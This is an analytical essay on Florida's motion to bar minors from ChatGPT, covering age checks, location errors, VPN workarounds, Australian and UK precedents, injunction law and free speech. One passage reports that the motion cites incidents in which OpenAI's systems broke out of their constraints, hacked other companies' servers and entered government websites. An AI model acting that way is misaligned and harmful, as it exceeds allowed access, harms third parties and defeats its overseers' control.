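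Identity documents used to check age can leak even when a service means to limit their use. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, said in October 2025 that attackers had broken into the systems of an outside customer-service provider and might have obtained photographs of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The provider had used the documents to review appeals about age.

The people exposed included users trying to correct a mistake about their age. In the worked example, the equivalent group would be the 135,000 adults the system wrongly flags. A promise to delete images after an automated check would not protect them if they then had to email a licence to a support team. An order requiring age checks would need to cover appeals and contractors as well as the main system.

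Some adults have no identity document to show. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that about 21 million American citizens of voting age had no current driving licence, and about 2.6 million had no government photo identification of any kind. Recent migrants and younger people are among those less likely to hold official documents, according to the Australian trial. Young adults would be the most likely to need a document after a face estimate, yet they are less likely to have one.

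Some newer designs let people prove their age to a service without revealing who they are. A trusted body, such as a government agency or a bank, checks the person's age and puts a digitally signed statement on their phone that contains only "over 18". When OpenAI requests proof of age, the phone sends the statement and OpenAI checks the signature. In a well-designed system, the trusted body doesn't learn which service requested the proof.

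If the phone shows every company the same signed statement, the companies could compare records and recognise the user. One solution is to issue many statements and use each only once. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way for the phone to show that it holds a valid statement without revealing it. The European Commission published a design for an age-checking app along these lines in July 2025.

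Companies already sell simpler versions. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Part A*, Yoti offers one-time and reusable age tokens, and One Click Group ties an encrypted token to the user's device. One Click Group also uses face recognition to confirm that the right person is holding the device. Without that check, a child could use a parent's phone to pass as an adult.

These tokens preserve the anonymity of adults who can prove their age once, but they do little for those without a document. The Australian trial concluded that a face estimate is not currently suitable as the basis for a reusable credential, because it is only a probability. A 19-year-old without a licence might therefore have to repeat the face check, with a good chance of failing each time. To be both private and fair to adults, Florida's system would have to offer another way to get a token, such as a bank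 record or an in-person check.

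## Applying and enforcing the order in Florida

To obey the order, OpenAI would have to determine whether each ChatGPT user is under 18 and in Florida. It could quickly remove teenagers who gave their true age, but it would have much more trouble with minors who lied about their age, use ChatGPT without an account, or appear to be in another state. Australia and the UK have tried similar rules for other services, and both found that companies can quickly close or block a great deal, but many people still find a way in.

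### Who counts as a minor in Florida

According to Stan, the request covers "minors in Florida", which could mean minors who live in the state, are physically there, or have an internet connection that appears to be there. Law360's summary includes no geographic limit, so read literally it would cover every minor OpenAI serves. Florida probably doesn't mean that, since the Attorney General's complaint is about harm to consumers in the state.

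A rule based on residence would apply to a 16-year-old from Miami at a summer camp in Georgia, but not to a 16-year-old from Ohio on holiday in Orlando. OpenAI would also need users' home addresses, which people don't have to give for a free account.

A rule based on physical presence is closer to how state laws usually work, but it would also apply to visitors. Florida's tourism agency estimates that the state had about 143 million of them in 2024. A visiting teenager would lose access to ChatGPT while in Florida.

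The connection is the easiest of the three to check, but it shows where the network is, which may not be where the person is. A judge could make physical presence the legal rule and let OpenAI rely on the connection unless it has better information. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Florida has proposed anything like this.

### Which products the order would cover

The reported wording makes clear that the order is about ChatGPT. It would presumably cover the website and the apps, on free and paid plans.

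The order would probably cover logged-out use, because someone who types a question without signing in is still using ChatGPT. Florida has already objected to OpenAI's collection of data from these visitors, so the state is unlikely to accept an exemption. OpenAI could check visitors' ages before their first message or switch off logged-out use in Florida. Switching it off would be simpler, but adults who prefer not to register would lose it too.

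It is less clear how the order would apply to school and university accounts. Some universities buy ChatGPT for their students, and a first-year student may be 17. OpenAI announced age prediction for its consumer plans, so it might need universities to supply birth dates for these accounts. A judge could exempt supervised use in education, but Florida would then have to explain why teenagers can safely use ChatGPT for coursework when it calls the product unsafe for them.

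Products from other companies seem to fall outside the request. Many businesses pay to build OpenAI's models into their own apps, such as a homework tutor or a shop's help desk, and OpenAI often knows nothing about the people using those apps. Those businesses aren't defendants, and a Florida injunction generally binds only the defendants, the people who work for them and others who knowingly help them disobey. Products that pass questions to ChatGPT itself, as Apple's Siri has done since 2024, are harder cases.

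The separate request about children under 13 may be broader. In June, the Florida Attorney General sought to bar OpenAI from collecting these children's data "either directly or indirectly". If the motion keeps that phrase, it could cover data that a ten-year-old types into another company's app, such as a homework tutor, and that ends up with OpenAI, even if another part of the order doesn't cover that app.

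### How OpenAI would estimate location

Every device that connects to a website sends it an IP address, a number that identifies the connection. Commercial databases use registration records and network measurements to match blocks of these numbers to places. The databases usually get the country right but are less reliable about the state.

Ordinary network operations can cause these errors. A mobile operator may carry a phone's traffic to a gateway in another state before it reaches the internet, and a company may route all its employees' traffic through its head office. Operators also move blocks of addresses from one area to another, and location databases take time to reflect the change. Someone in Pensacola, near Florida's western border, might therefore appear to be in Mobile, Alabama, and someone in Mobile might be asked to prove their age because of a Florida order.

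OpenAI could use other location signals, but each has a weakness. A billing address shows where the person paying lives, and that person may be a parent in another state. People keep their phone numbers when they move, so an area code may not match where they live now. A phone can report its position precisely, but only if the user allows it.

Betting apps in the US enforce state borders fairly well by requiring the phone's precise location and blocking bets without it. If OpenAI did the same, it would have to track the location of adults and children who only want help with an essay. Florida's complaint lists location among the data it says OpenAI wrongly collects from under-13s, so this method would expand a kind of data collection the state objects to.

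Location errors add to the age errors. In the earlier example, Florida has 3,000,000 users, 300,000 of them minors, and the system catches 90% of the minors it checks. If 5% of the minors appeared to be outside Florida, OpenAI would never check those 15,000 and would miss 28,500 of the other 285,000. The total missed would rise from 30,000 to 43,500.

OpenAI could avoid the location problem by excluding minors throughout the US. That would be simpler to run, but it would give one county court's temporary order a national effect. Minors in the other 49 states would lose ChatGPT even though no court had considered their case.

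### The first days and weeks

OpenAI could begin with accounts whose owners have said they are under 18. It already gives these accounts the teenage version of ChatGPT, so it would only have to find the ones that connect from Florida and block them.

OpenAI would next have to deal with the accounts that age prediction classifies as belonging to minors. Some of these users are adults (135,000 in the worked example), who can currently use the teenage version without proving their age. Under the order, that version would no longer be available to them. OpenAI would need enough staff to handle appeals before it locked the accounts, or adults could lose access to their work for weeks.

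OpenAI would also need to change registration for new users in Florida. Asking for a birth date wouldn't be enough, so it would have to verify their ages or watch new accounts closely.

Suspending accounts would be better than deleting them, because a higher court might overturn a temporary injunction and teenagers may have months of schoolwork in their conversations. The conversations may also be evidence in this lawsuit or another. OpenAI could let suspended users download their files, and it would have to decide how to handle paid subscriptions.

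Some teenagers may rely on ChatGPT for emotional support, and cutting them off overnight could harm them. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, it first limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit over several weeks. A Florida judge could allow a similar phase-out, with information about where else to find help, though the state would have difficulty reconciling a delay with its claim that the danger is urgent.

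Parents would also stop receiving alerts about self-harm when OpenAI suspended a teenager's linked account. If the teenager then got back in with a false age, the parent would know less than before.

### Ways around the order

The best-known way around location checks is a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location from websites by routing traffic through its own computers, so the VPN's location appears instead. People use VPNs for ordinary reasons such as security at work, so OpenAI couldn't treat every VPN user as a child in Florida. It could ask VPN users to prove their age wherever they seem to be, but that would extend the checks to adults across the country.

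On 1 January 2025, Florida began requiring pornography sites to check ages, and Pornhub blocked visitors from the state rather than comply. The review site vpnMentor reported that demand for VPNs in Florida rose by 1,150% within hours. vpnMentor earns money from VPN companies, and its figure doesn't separate children from adults who didn't want to show identification. Still, it suggests that many Floridians know how to hide their location.

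Shared accounts are a less obvious problem. If a mother and her 14-year-old use the same account, the age and payment details are the mother's, but the activity is a mix of both people's. OpenAI would have to either let the child keep using ChatGPT or lock out the mother too.

A teenager could also switch to another chatbot, which takes no technical skill. The order would bind OpenAI and Altman but none of their competitors. Some rivals might be safer than ChatGPT and others worse. In Clark's small test, the companion chatbot Nomi did much worse. If many teenagers moved to products like Nomi, the order could leave them worse off even if OpenAI fully complied. OpenAI's complaint to Walker and Lotz that rules should cover the whole industry is self-interested, but it is right on this point.

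The order would still have some effect, because many children won't bother to get around a barrier, especially younger ones who use ChatGPT out of curiosity. It would probably have the least effect on the teenagers who depend on the chatbot most, and they are the ones Florida is most worried about.

### What happened in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The rule applies only to accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch public videos without signing in. Florida's order would have a similar gap if it left out logged-out use.

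In January 2026 the Australian government announced the first results, saying that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta had closed nearly 550,000 of these on Instagram, Facebook and Threads.

But Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. Many of them must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably inactive, so the total can't show how many children stopped using social media.

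A March 2026 report from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, was much less encouraging. The regulator surveyed parents whose children had accounts before the rule began, and for several of the biggest platforms, about seven in ten said their child still had one. Parents don't always know, so the true share could be higher. The regulator raised concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. One complaint was that children could retry an age check until they passed.

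Judging by the Australian numbers, the count of closed accounts may be a poor measure of success in Florida. OpenAI could truthfully report that it had closed hundreds of thousands of accounts while most of the teenagers who owned them were still using ChatGPT.

### What happened in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025 on services that allow pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The checks control access to that material, but children may still use the rest of a service. Companies can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

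Ofcom, the regulator, found that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks began to more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to about 900,000 by November. These figures include adults, who also had reasons to avoid uploading a selfie, so they give only a loose upper limit on how many children evaded the checks.

The checks reduced traffic. Ofcom said that visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third in the first three months. Some of the missing visitors were probably using VPNs, which make a user in Britain appear to be in another country.

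Others went to sites that ignored the law. In August 2025 The Washington Post examined 90 of the pornography sites most popular in the UK and found 14 without age checks. All 14 had gained visitors, and one had doubled its traffic in a year. Ofcom could pursue these sites for breaking UK law, but a rival chatbot company that accepted teenagers turned away by OpenAI wouldn't be breaking the Florida order.

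Ofcom has fined some companies, with mixed success. In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate checks. In October it had fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay. Florida would have more leverage over OpenAI, which has lawyers in the case and a large business in the state to protect.

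### A court order about one ChatGPT user

A California court has already ordered OpenAI to keep someone off ChatGPT, but the order covered a single man whose identity the company knew. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The company also had to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April.

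She had asked for more. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep the man off all its products, make sure he hadn't opened new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, and warn other possible victims. They argued that OpenAI could comply because they had told it who he was and it had his account information.

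That argument doesn't work for Florida's minors. Nobody can give OpenAI a list of them, and the list would change every day as people moved, travelled and turned 18. In California, OpenAI could obey the main part of the order by leaving one account locked, as it had already done on 8 April, and anyone could check by looking at that account. In Florida, it would have to examine millions of people to find the minors, and most of its mistakes would affect people who had nothing to do with the case.

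The application describes problems with reviewing even one known user's account. It alleges that OpenAI banned the man in August 2025 after its safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed itself the next day and apologised to him. If that is accurate, a human review made the outcome worse. Under Florida's order, OpenAI's reviewers would face thousands of appeals and would have to distinguish wrongly excluded adults from 16-year-olds who convincingly claim to be adults.

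### What would count as compliance

If the order simply said that no minor in Florida may use ChatGPT, OpenAI would probably break it on the first day. The company might respond by demanding identity documents from every user in the state, which in the worked example would shut out 540,000 adults.

OpenAI could meet a duty to take reasonable steps, like Australia's, but the two sides could dispute what counts as reasonable. OpenAI could say that age prediction is already enough, and Florida has said that OpenAI's present measures are inadequate. An injunction must also be specific enough for the company to know what it must do, and "reasonable" may be too vague without more detail.

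The most practical order would list the measures and set targets for the results. It could require OpenAI to:

- block accounts whose owners say they are under 18;
- check age before any logged-out conversation;
- limit how often someone can retry a failed check;
- decide adults' appeals within a few days;
- report how many minors it misses and how many adults it wrongly blocks.

Someone would then have to check the reports. Press accounts of the motion don't mention an auditor for this request, although Florida wants independent safeguards for OpenAI's new models. The attorney general's office could run its own tests by having adult investigators sign up for ChatGPT in Florida and behave like 14-year-olds. These tests would be cheap and reveal obvious failures. But the investigators would be guessing at how teenagers behave, and OpenAI would object that its opponent in the lawsuit was judging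 its compliance.

An independent auditor whom both sides accepted would be better. The auditor could recruit volunteer families, whose true ages and locations would be known, and measure how many minors get through and how many parents get blocked. The test would need a fairly large sample. If the system misses 10% of minors, about five would get through in a test of 50, but chance could easily make that two or nine.

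The auditor wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations for this. The California court gave one man's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman he had allegedly threatened. Handing over the private conversations of thousands of Florida teenagers to prove their age would be much harder to justify.

### Contempt and penalties

If OpenAI disobeyed the order, Florida could ask the judge to hold it in contempt of court. Civil contempt is meant to make a party comply, typically through a fine that grows until it does, and applies only if the party is able to comply. Criminal contempt punishes deliberate defiance and must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt.

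A single 15-year-old getting past a working age check would therefore be a poor basis for contempt. OpenAI would give the judge strong grounds if it refused to install the check or left logged-out use open after being ordered to close it. The judge could hold Altman personally in contempt if the order named him and he deliberately prevented OpenAI from complying.

FDUTPA's penalties of up to $10,000 punish wilful violations of the consumer protection law itself, so Florida would have to prove at trial that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, deceptive or unconscionable. Disobeying the temporary injunction wouldn't prove that, and OpenAI could still face penalties for its earlier conduct even if it complied.

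The total would depend on how the court counted violations, and the Florida Attorney General didn't specify a method in the list of final requests. The table assumes that the 30,000 missed minors from the earlier example each use ChatGPT for a year.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each minor | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Each minor in each month | 360,000 | $3.6 billion |
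| Each conversation, at two a week | 3,120,000 | $31.2 billion |

These are maximums, and a judge could set a far lower amount. The second and third methods would produce sums largely unrelated to any harm Florida has shown.

Florida would also have to show that the violations were wilful. That would be difficult if a minor slipped through a system the court had approved. It would be much easier if a child had told ChatGPT she was 12 and OpenAI had left her account open for another six months.

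## What Florida must show to get a temporary injunction

To get its order before trial, Florida must persuade the judge that it is likely to win the case, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, that money could not make up for that harm, and that the order would serve the public interest. The state has an advantage on harm because it is suing under a consumer protection law that authorises injunctions. Its main difficulty is showing that it is likely to win, because most of what it calls unfair to children is a lack of safeguards, and a court can order safeguards without excluding anyone.

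### How the test works when the state sues

Florida's Supreme Court applied the four requirements in 2021 in *Florida Department of Health v. Florigrown*, a dispute over medical marijuana licences. Florigrown lost its injunction because it had not shown a "substantial likelihood" of success, which requires more than a reasonable argument.

Rule 1.610 of Florida's civil procedure rules sets the procedure. Equal Ground Education Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2026) invokes the same rule in an unrelated case against Florida's Secretary of State. A judge who grants an injunction must give reasons, and appeals courts expect findings of fact on each requirement. OpenAI could appeal immediately, so an appeals court might soon overturn an injunction based on weak findings.

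Florida therefore needs evidence. Its complaint isn't evidence, because lawyers signed it but nobody swore that its facts were true. Testimony from a Florida parent, or from a researcher who has tested the current version of ChatGPT for teenagers, would help the state more than another news article.

FDUTPA lets the attorney general sue to stop violations and lets the court place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities. Florida appeals courts have also made it easier for governments to get injunctions when they use their police power, their general authority to protect public health and safety. In those cases the judge presumes irreparable harm and does not consider whether another remedy is available. The state can argue that the same presumption applies here.

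OpenAI can reply that many of those cases involved a city or county enforcing a specific local rule. FDUTPA has no rule about chatbots, and the main dispute is whether OpenAI has violated it. Even if the judge accepts the presumption, it covers only harm from a likely violation. If the violation is a failure to check ages, the judge can presume that this failure harms children, but not that every teenager's use of ChatGPT is harmful.

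Rule 1.610 normally requires a party seeking a temporary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The judge may excuse the state from posting one. In Florida the bond generally limits what a wrongly restrained party can recover, so without one OpenAI might get nothing for lost subscriptions or the cost of new age checks. Users whom OpenAI wrongly locked out would get nothing even if the state posted a bond.

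The state's nuisance statute also allows a temporary injunction without a bond. But the legislature wrote it mainly for places, such as a building that endangers public health, so it fits a chatbot awkwardly. The statute also doesn't allow an order to stop lawful business unrelated to the nuisance, and excluding minors from ChatGPT would stop lawful business such as helping a 16-year-old with algebra.

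### Whether it is unfair to let minors use ChatGPT

Florida has two tests for an unfair practice. Under the older one, which the Florida Attorney General's Office takes from *PNR v. Beacon Property Management* (2003), the state would have to identify an established public policy against teenagers using chatbots.

Existing laws on children and the internet don't support excluding everyone under 18 from ChatGPT. COPPA covers only children under 13. A 2024 Florida law keeps children under 14 off some social media platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15, but leaves 16- and 17-year-olds free to join. Florida does set a minimum age of 18 for pornography sites, but ChatGPT is mostly used for other things. Together, these laws suggest a policy of protecting younger children and involving parents, rather than treating a 17-year-old like a 12-year-old.

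Under the newer test, a court weighs the injury against the benefits and considers whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. The state cites *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond* (2014), in which car owners complained that their headlights were too easy to steal. The appeals court wouldn't let them sue as a class, partly because an owner who knew about the thefts before buying could have avoided the loss.

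Parents can link their account to their child's, set quiet hours or forbid ChatGPT only if they know the child uses it. This supports a rule requiring OpenAI to get a parent's consent, because the rule would inform parents who don't know. It is a weaker reason to overrule parents who know and have agreed.

Florida says the public can't avoid ChatGPT's dangers because the defendants "take no effort to make the public aware of them". If lack of awareness is the problem, the obvious remedy is a warning, which would be an even milder measure.

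The state asserts that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits but doesn't try to measure what teenagers gain from it. OpenAI will presumably describe students who use ChatGPT to study, and the judge will have to weigh that benefit against harms whose frequency nobody has established.

The complaint lists ten unfair practices, and five of them mention children. Two of those five differ only in whether OpenAI's age checks are inadequate or absent, so the table combines them.

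| What Florida calls unfair | OpenAI's likely reply | An order that would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering content unsuitable for children without adequate age verification, or any | Age prediction has run since January 2026, and minors get restricted content | Better age checks |
| Making the product easily accessible to children without parental consent | The terms already require permission | Consent that OpenAI confirms with a parent |
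| Making tips on self-harm, eating disorders and mass murder readily available, including to young children | Newer models and the teenage version restrict this material | Stricter content rules, with independent tests |
| Including features that promote compulsive, prolonged and unhealthy use, including by children | Teenagers get break reminders, and parents can set quiet hours | Removing or limiting those features |

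OpenAI's weakest reply is on consent, because the company doesn't check whether a parent has agreed. The state has a good chance of showing that this is unfair, at least for younger children. The state's claim about compulsive use is harder to prove, since its best evidence of dependence among teenagers concerns Character.AI rather than ChatGPT.

None of the four necessarily leads to exclusion. To justify excluding minors, Florida has to argue that the safeguards can't work, or can't work soon enough, and that ChatGPT is too dangerous for minors without working safeguards. It could support this with the leaked finding that age prediction missed about 12% of minors. But an order to exclude minors would depend on the same age checks, which would miss many of the same children.

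Federal practice somewhat supports Florida's case. Under FDUTPA, courts must give great weight to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the federal courts interpret the similar federal ban on unfair practices. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney settled a case against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app. They accused the company of unfairly marketing the app to children and teenagers, and the settlement banned it from offering the app to anyone under 18.

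NGL's agreement to exclude all minors is the closest precedent for Florida's request. It shows that regulators will seek this remedy under this kind of law, but because NGL agreed to it, no judge had to decide whether the law required it. NGL's app also had only one function, while teenagers can use ChatGPT for many purposes, including chemistry and companionship.

An earlier FTC settlement suggests a narrower remedy than excluding minors. In 2022 the agency accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of unfairly exposing children and teenagers to strangers by leaving voice and text chat on by default. Epic agreed to turn those features off by default for minors, who could keep playing.

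OpenAI can also argue from the text of FDUTPA, which doesn't apply to claims for personal injury or death. Suicide and self-harm are the gravest injuries in the case, and OpenAI can say the legislature left them to other areas of law, such as negligence. The state can answer that it wants to stop a business practice and isn't seeking compensation under FDUTPA for anyone's death. That seems the better reading of the exemption when the state is asking for an injunction, but a judge could still hesitate to rest the FDUTPA claim on the deaths.

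### Whether the harm can wait for a trial

The complaint says little about urgency. Its four FDUTPA counts repeat the same sentence, which claims that the public will suffer irreparable injury unless the court stops the defendants "temporarily and permanently". The facts in the complaint support that claim more persuasively, because money can't undo a suicide, and a 13-year-old who starves herself on a chatbot's advice may never fully recover.

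For the same reason, OpenAI is unlikely to succeed by arguing that damages would be enough. It has a better argument about timing, because much of the state's evidence about minors concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has withdrawn. Florida would need to show that current models still endanger minors despite the version for teenagers that OpenAI expanded in August.

Most of the new evidence in the motion doesn't do this. Sutton links the state's request for immediate restrictions to incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke out of their constraints, hacked other companies' servers and got into government websites. Walker and Lotz report that the motion also cites tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. These incidents may justify an urgent order about how OpenAI builds and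 tests its models. But a judge should consider the harm behind each request separately, and excluding minors from ChatGPT would not prevent AI agents from breaking into servers.

OpenAI may also ask why the state waited. Florida sued on 1 June but didn't ask for a temporary injunction until 28 September, almost four months later. Courts often treat such a delay as a sign that the harm isn't urgent.

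Florida has a reasonable explanation for much of the delay. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the references to COPPA raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On 10 July, the state asked for the case to be sent back to state court. It could have sought an injunction from Judge Cannon in the meantime, but it was arguing that her court had no power over the case. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported the return on 10 September, and the state filed its injunction motion 18 days later. The move to federal court doesn't explain why the state didn't file the motion with its complaint.

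### The public interest

The attorney general's office says it has determined that the lawsuit serves the public interest. A judge will probably respect that view, but it concerns the whole lawsuit. The judge must still decide whether the temporary injunction would do more good than harm.

The state's case is that teenagers can do without a chatbot for a year if that prevents deaths, which can't be undone. If the judge believes the order would prevent even a few deaths, the inconvenience to everyone else will seem minor.

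OpenAI can reply that the order might not prevent the harms, because teenagers could lie about their age or move to another chatbot. It can add that the order would burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the worked example, the age checks wrongly flagged 135,000 adults. Teenagers would lose study tools, and parents with linked accounts would lose alerts about self-harm. OpenAI can also raise its free speech objections here, because an unconstitutional order would not serve the public interest.

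### Whether the order can go beyond the complaint

The state didn't ask in June for all minors to be excluded, and Florida courts generally don't grant relief that the pleadings didn't raise, because a defendant needs a fair chance to respond. In a related principle, the US Supreme Court said in *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945) that a temporary injunction may grant the same kind of relief the court could grant at the end of the case. That decision doesn't bind state judges here, but its reasoning is sensible because a temporary order is supposed to protect the final one.

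Florida can point to the accusation in its complaint that the defendants had "not taken steps to prevent [minors'] use of ChatGPT". This appeared in the factual section rather than the list of requests, but it gave OpenAI notice that the state objected to minors using the product at all.

The other part is the claim about age verification. It would support a full exclusion only if no version of ChatGPT were suitable for teenagers, so the argument still depends on whether the teenage version is safe.

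The request for "other and further relief" adds very little. Nearly every complaint ends with such a phrase, and if it let a court order anything, the nine requests before it would be unnecessary. It can cover a detail the state left out, such as a compliance deadline, but hardly a ban affecting perhaps hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

Still, this objection probably won't defeat the request by itself. OpenAI knows from the motion what the state wants and can respond before the judge decides. Florida could also ask to amend its complaint. It should do so anyway if it still wants to exclude minors permanently, because otherwise it would be asking for more in the temporary order than in the final one.

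### Whether exclusion preserves the existing situation

A temporary injunction usually preserves the existing situation until trial. Florida courts generally define that situation as the last settled state of affairs before the dispute began. OpenAI originally required ChatGPT users to be at least 18, but lowered the minimum age to 13 in 2023. By the time Florida sued, teenagers had been allowed on ChatGPT for about three years.

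Excluding minors would change the current situation. The order might be worded as a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors, but OpenAI would have to build new age checks, close accounts and handle users' appeals. Before trial, courts are more reluctant to order a defendant to act than to order it to stop doing something, and they usually want a particularly clear case before ordering it to act.

The state can reply that courts have no reason to preserve an illegal practice just because it has gone on for years. This is a good answer in principle, since nobody would expect a judge to let a company that had sold a dangerous toy since 2023 keep selling it until the verdict. But the danger and the illegality would have to be clear, and they are much less clear for a product that millions of people use without apparent injury.

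A judge could preserve the existing situation until trial by forbidding OpenAI to weaken its protections for minors. OpenAI would have to keep the teenage version, the parental controls and the alerts, and it could not launch its postponed erotic mode without the court's permission. Such an order would not burden OpenAI much, but it would do little for minors whom the current protections don't keep safe.

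### Whether "keep minors off" is specific enough

Rule 1.610 requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. An order that merely repeated the June request to stop "the acts and practices set forth above" would violate the rule, because OpenAI would have to search the complaint to learn what was forbidden.

"Keep minors off ChatGPT" specifies the result but not how OpenAI must achieve it. Even the narrower wording that Law360 reports, a ban on "offering ChatGPT to minors", leaves unclear whether giving access to a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 counts as "offering".

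The judge could easily fix this problem by forbidding OpenAI to serve anyone it knows is under 18, or anyone identified as under 18 by an approved age check specified in the order. OpenAI's objection would then be a reason to rewrite the order rather than refuse it. But a precise order would make the limits of exclusion obvious, since it would cover only the minors OpenAI could identify.

### The argument from OpenAI's own statements

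Florida tells the court that the defendants have already endorsed its request. According to Stan, the state writes in its motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports a similar claim by Uthmeier, that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology.

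A defendant's own words can be powerful evidence for the state. If Altman has said that AI development should slow down, his lawyers will have trouble arguing that no reasonable person would want that. But a statement by 1,300 employees across the industry isn't OpenAI's statement unless the company adopted it. Supporting a law that would bind every AI company is also different from agreeing to a court order that would bind only one.

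The larger problem is that these statements are about the pace of AI development. Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the motion if he "meant what he said about slowing down". Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models until it has better safeguards. A person can believe that the next model needs more testing and that a 16-year-old can safely use the current one.

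Florida could make better use of what OpenAI has said about young users. The company has promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom, and it has acknowledged that its age prediction is imperfect and its parental controls aren't foolproof. Those statements support an order for stronger age checks, even if the checks somewhat inconvenience adults. But OpenAI wasn't endorsing excluding minors, because it made the statements while explaining how it planned to keep teenagers on ChatGPT.

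## Free speech and federal law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. It binds state courts as well as Congress, so it applies when a state judge issues an injunction. Under Florida's order, OpenAI would have to stop answering everyone under 18 in the state, and those users would lose a source of information and a tool for writing. Free speech is probably OpenAI's best defence, and its defences under federal statutes look much weaker.

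### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

Courts usually uphold a business regulation if it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim, a test that governments rarely fail. Florida's order might have to pass only that test if ChatGPT's answers aren't speech, but the state would need a much stronger justification if they are.

The most relevant ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Orlando. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed.

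Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to the beer seller in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), whom the Supreme Court allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the seller couldn't serve. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She said the company had compared its chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) about whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company lets an AI decide which posts are hateful.

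Florida can cite Conway's order, but it carries limited weight. She left the question open, a state judge doesn't have to follow her, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026 before any appeals court had reviewed it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman says that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. OpenAI could rely on both its own right to publish ChatGPT's output and its users' right to receive it, while Goldman notes that Character AI relied on its users' right instead of its own.

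OpenAI also has a fairly good answer to Barrett's question. Its staff write rules for how its models should behave, including what to refuse and how to talk to teenagers. Those rules are human choices about what to say, even if nobody at OpenAI chooses the words of a particular answer.

No appeals court is known to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that a radio host brought after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. The judge applied the constitutional limits on defamation law, which exist to protect speech. That fits OpenAI's position better than Conway's order does, though the judge didn't have to decide whether AI output in general is speech.

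The users' right to receive information may matter more than the chatbot's legal status. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees, so it didn't matter whether the foreign publishers had any. By the same reasoning, a teenager could have a right to read ChatGPT's answers even though a chatbot has no rights.

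Denying free speech protection to chatbots' answers would give governments a lot of power. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a government could then order chatbots to recognise only two genders. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. Reasons like these would probably lead a higher court to treat most of ChatGPT's answers as speech.

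### What rights minors have

Minors have weaker free speech rights than adults, but the Supreme Court still protects those rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, under which the government needs a compelling reason and must restrict no more speech than that reason requires.

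California relied on psychological studies that linked violent games to aggression. The Court said the studies showed correlation rather than cause, and that the effects were small and hard to distinguish from those of cartoons. It also objected that California had restricted games but not other violent media, and that the state claimed the law helped parents even though it applied where parents had no objection.

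Florida's request has the same weaknesses. Its research on dependence and loneliness can't show that ChatGPT caused either in teenagers, and the order it seeks wouldn't cover rival chatbots. The order would also exclude teenagers whose parents approve, while California's law let parents buy the games for their children.

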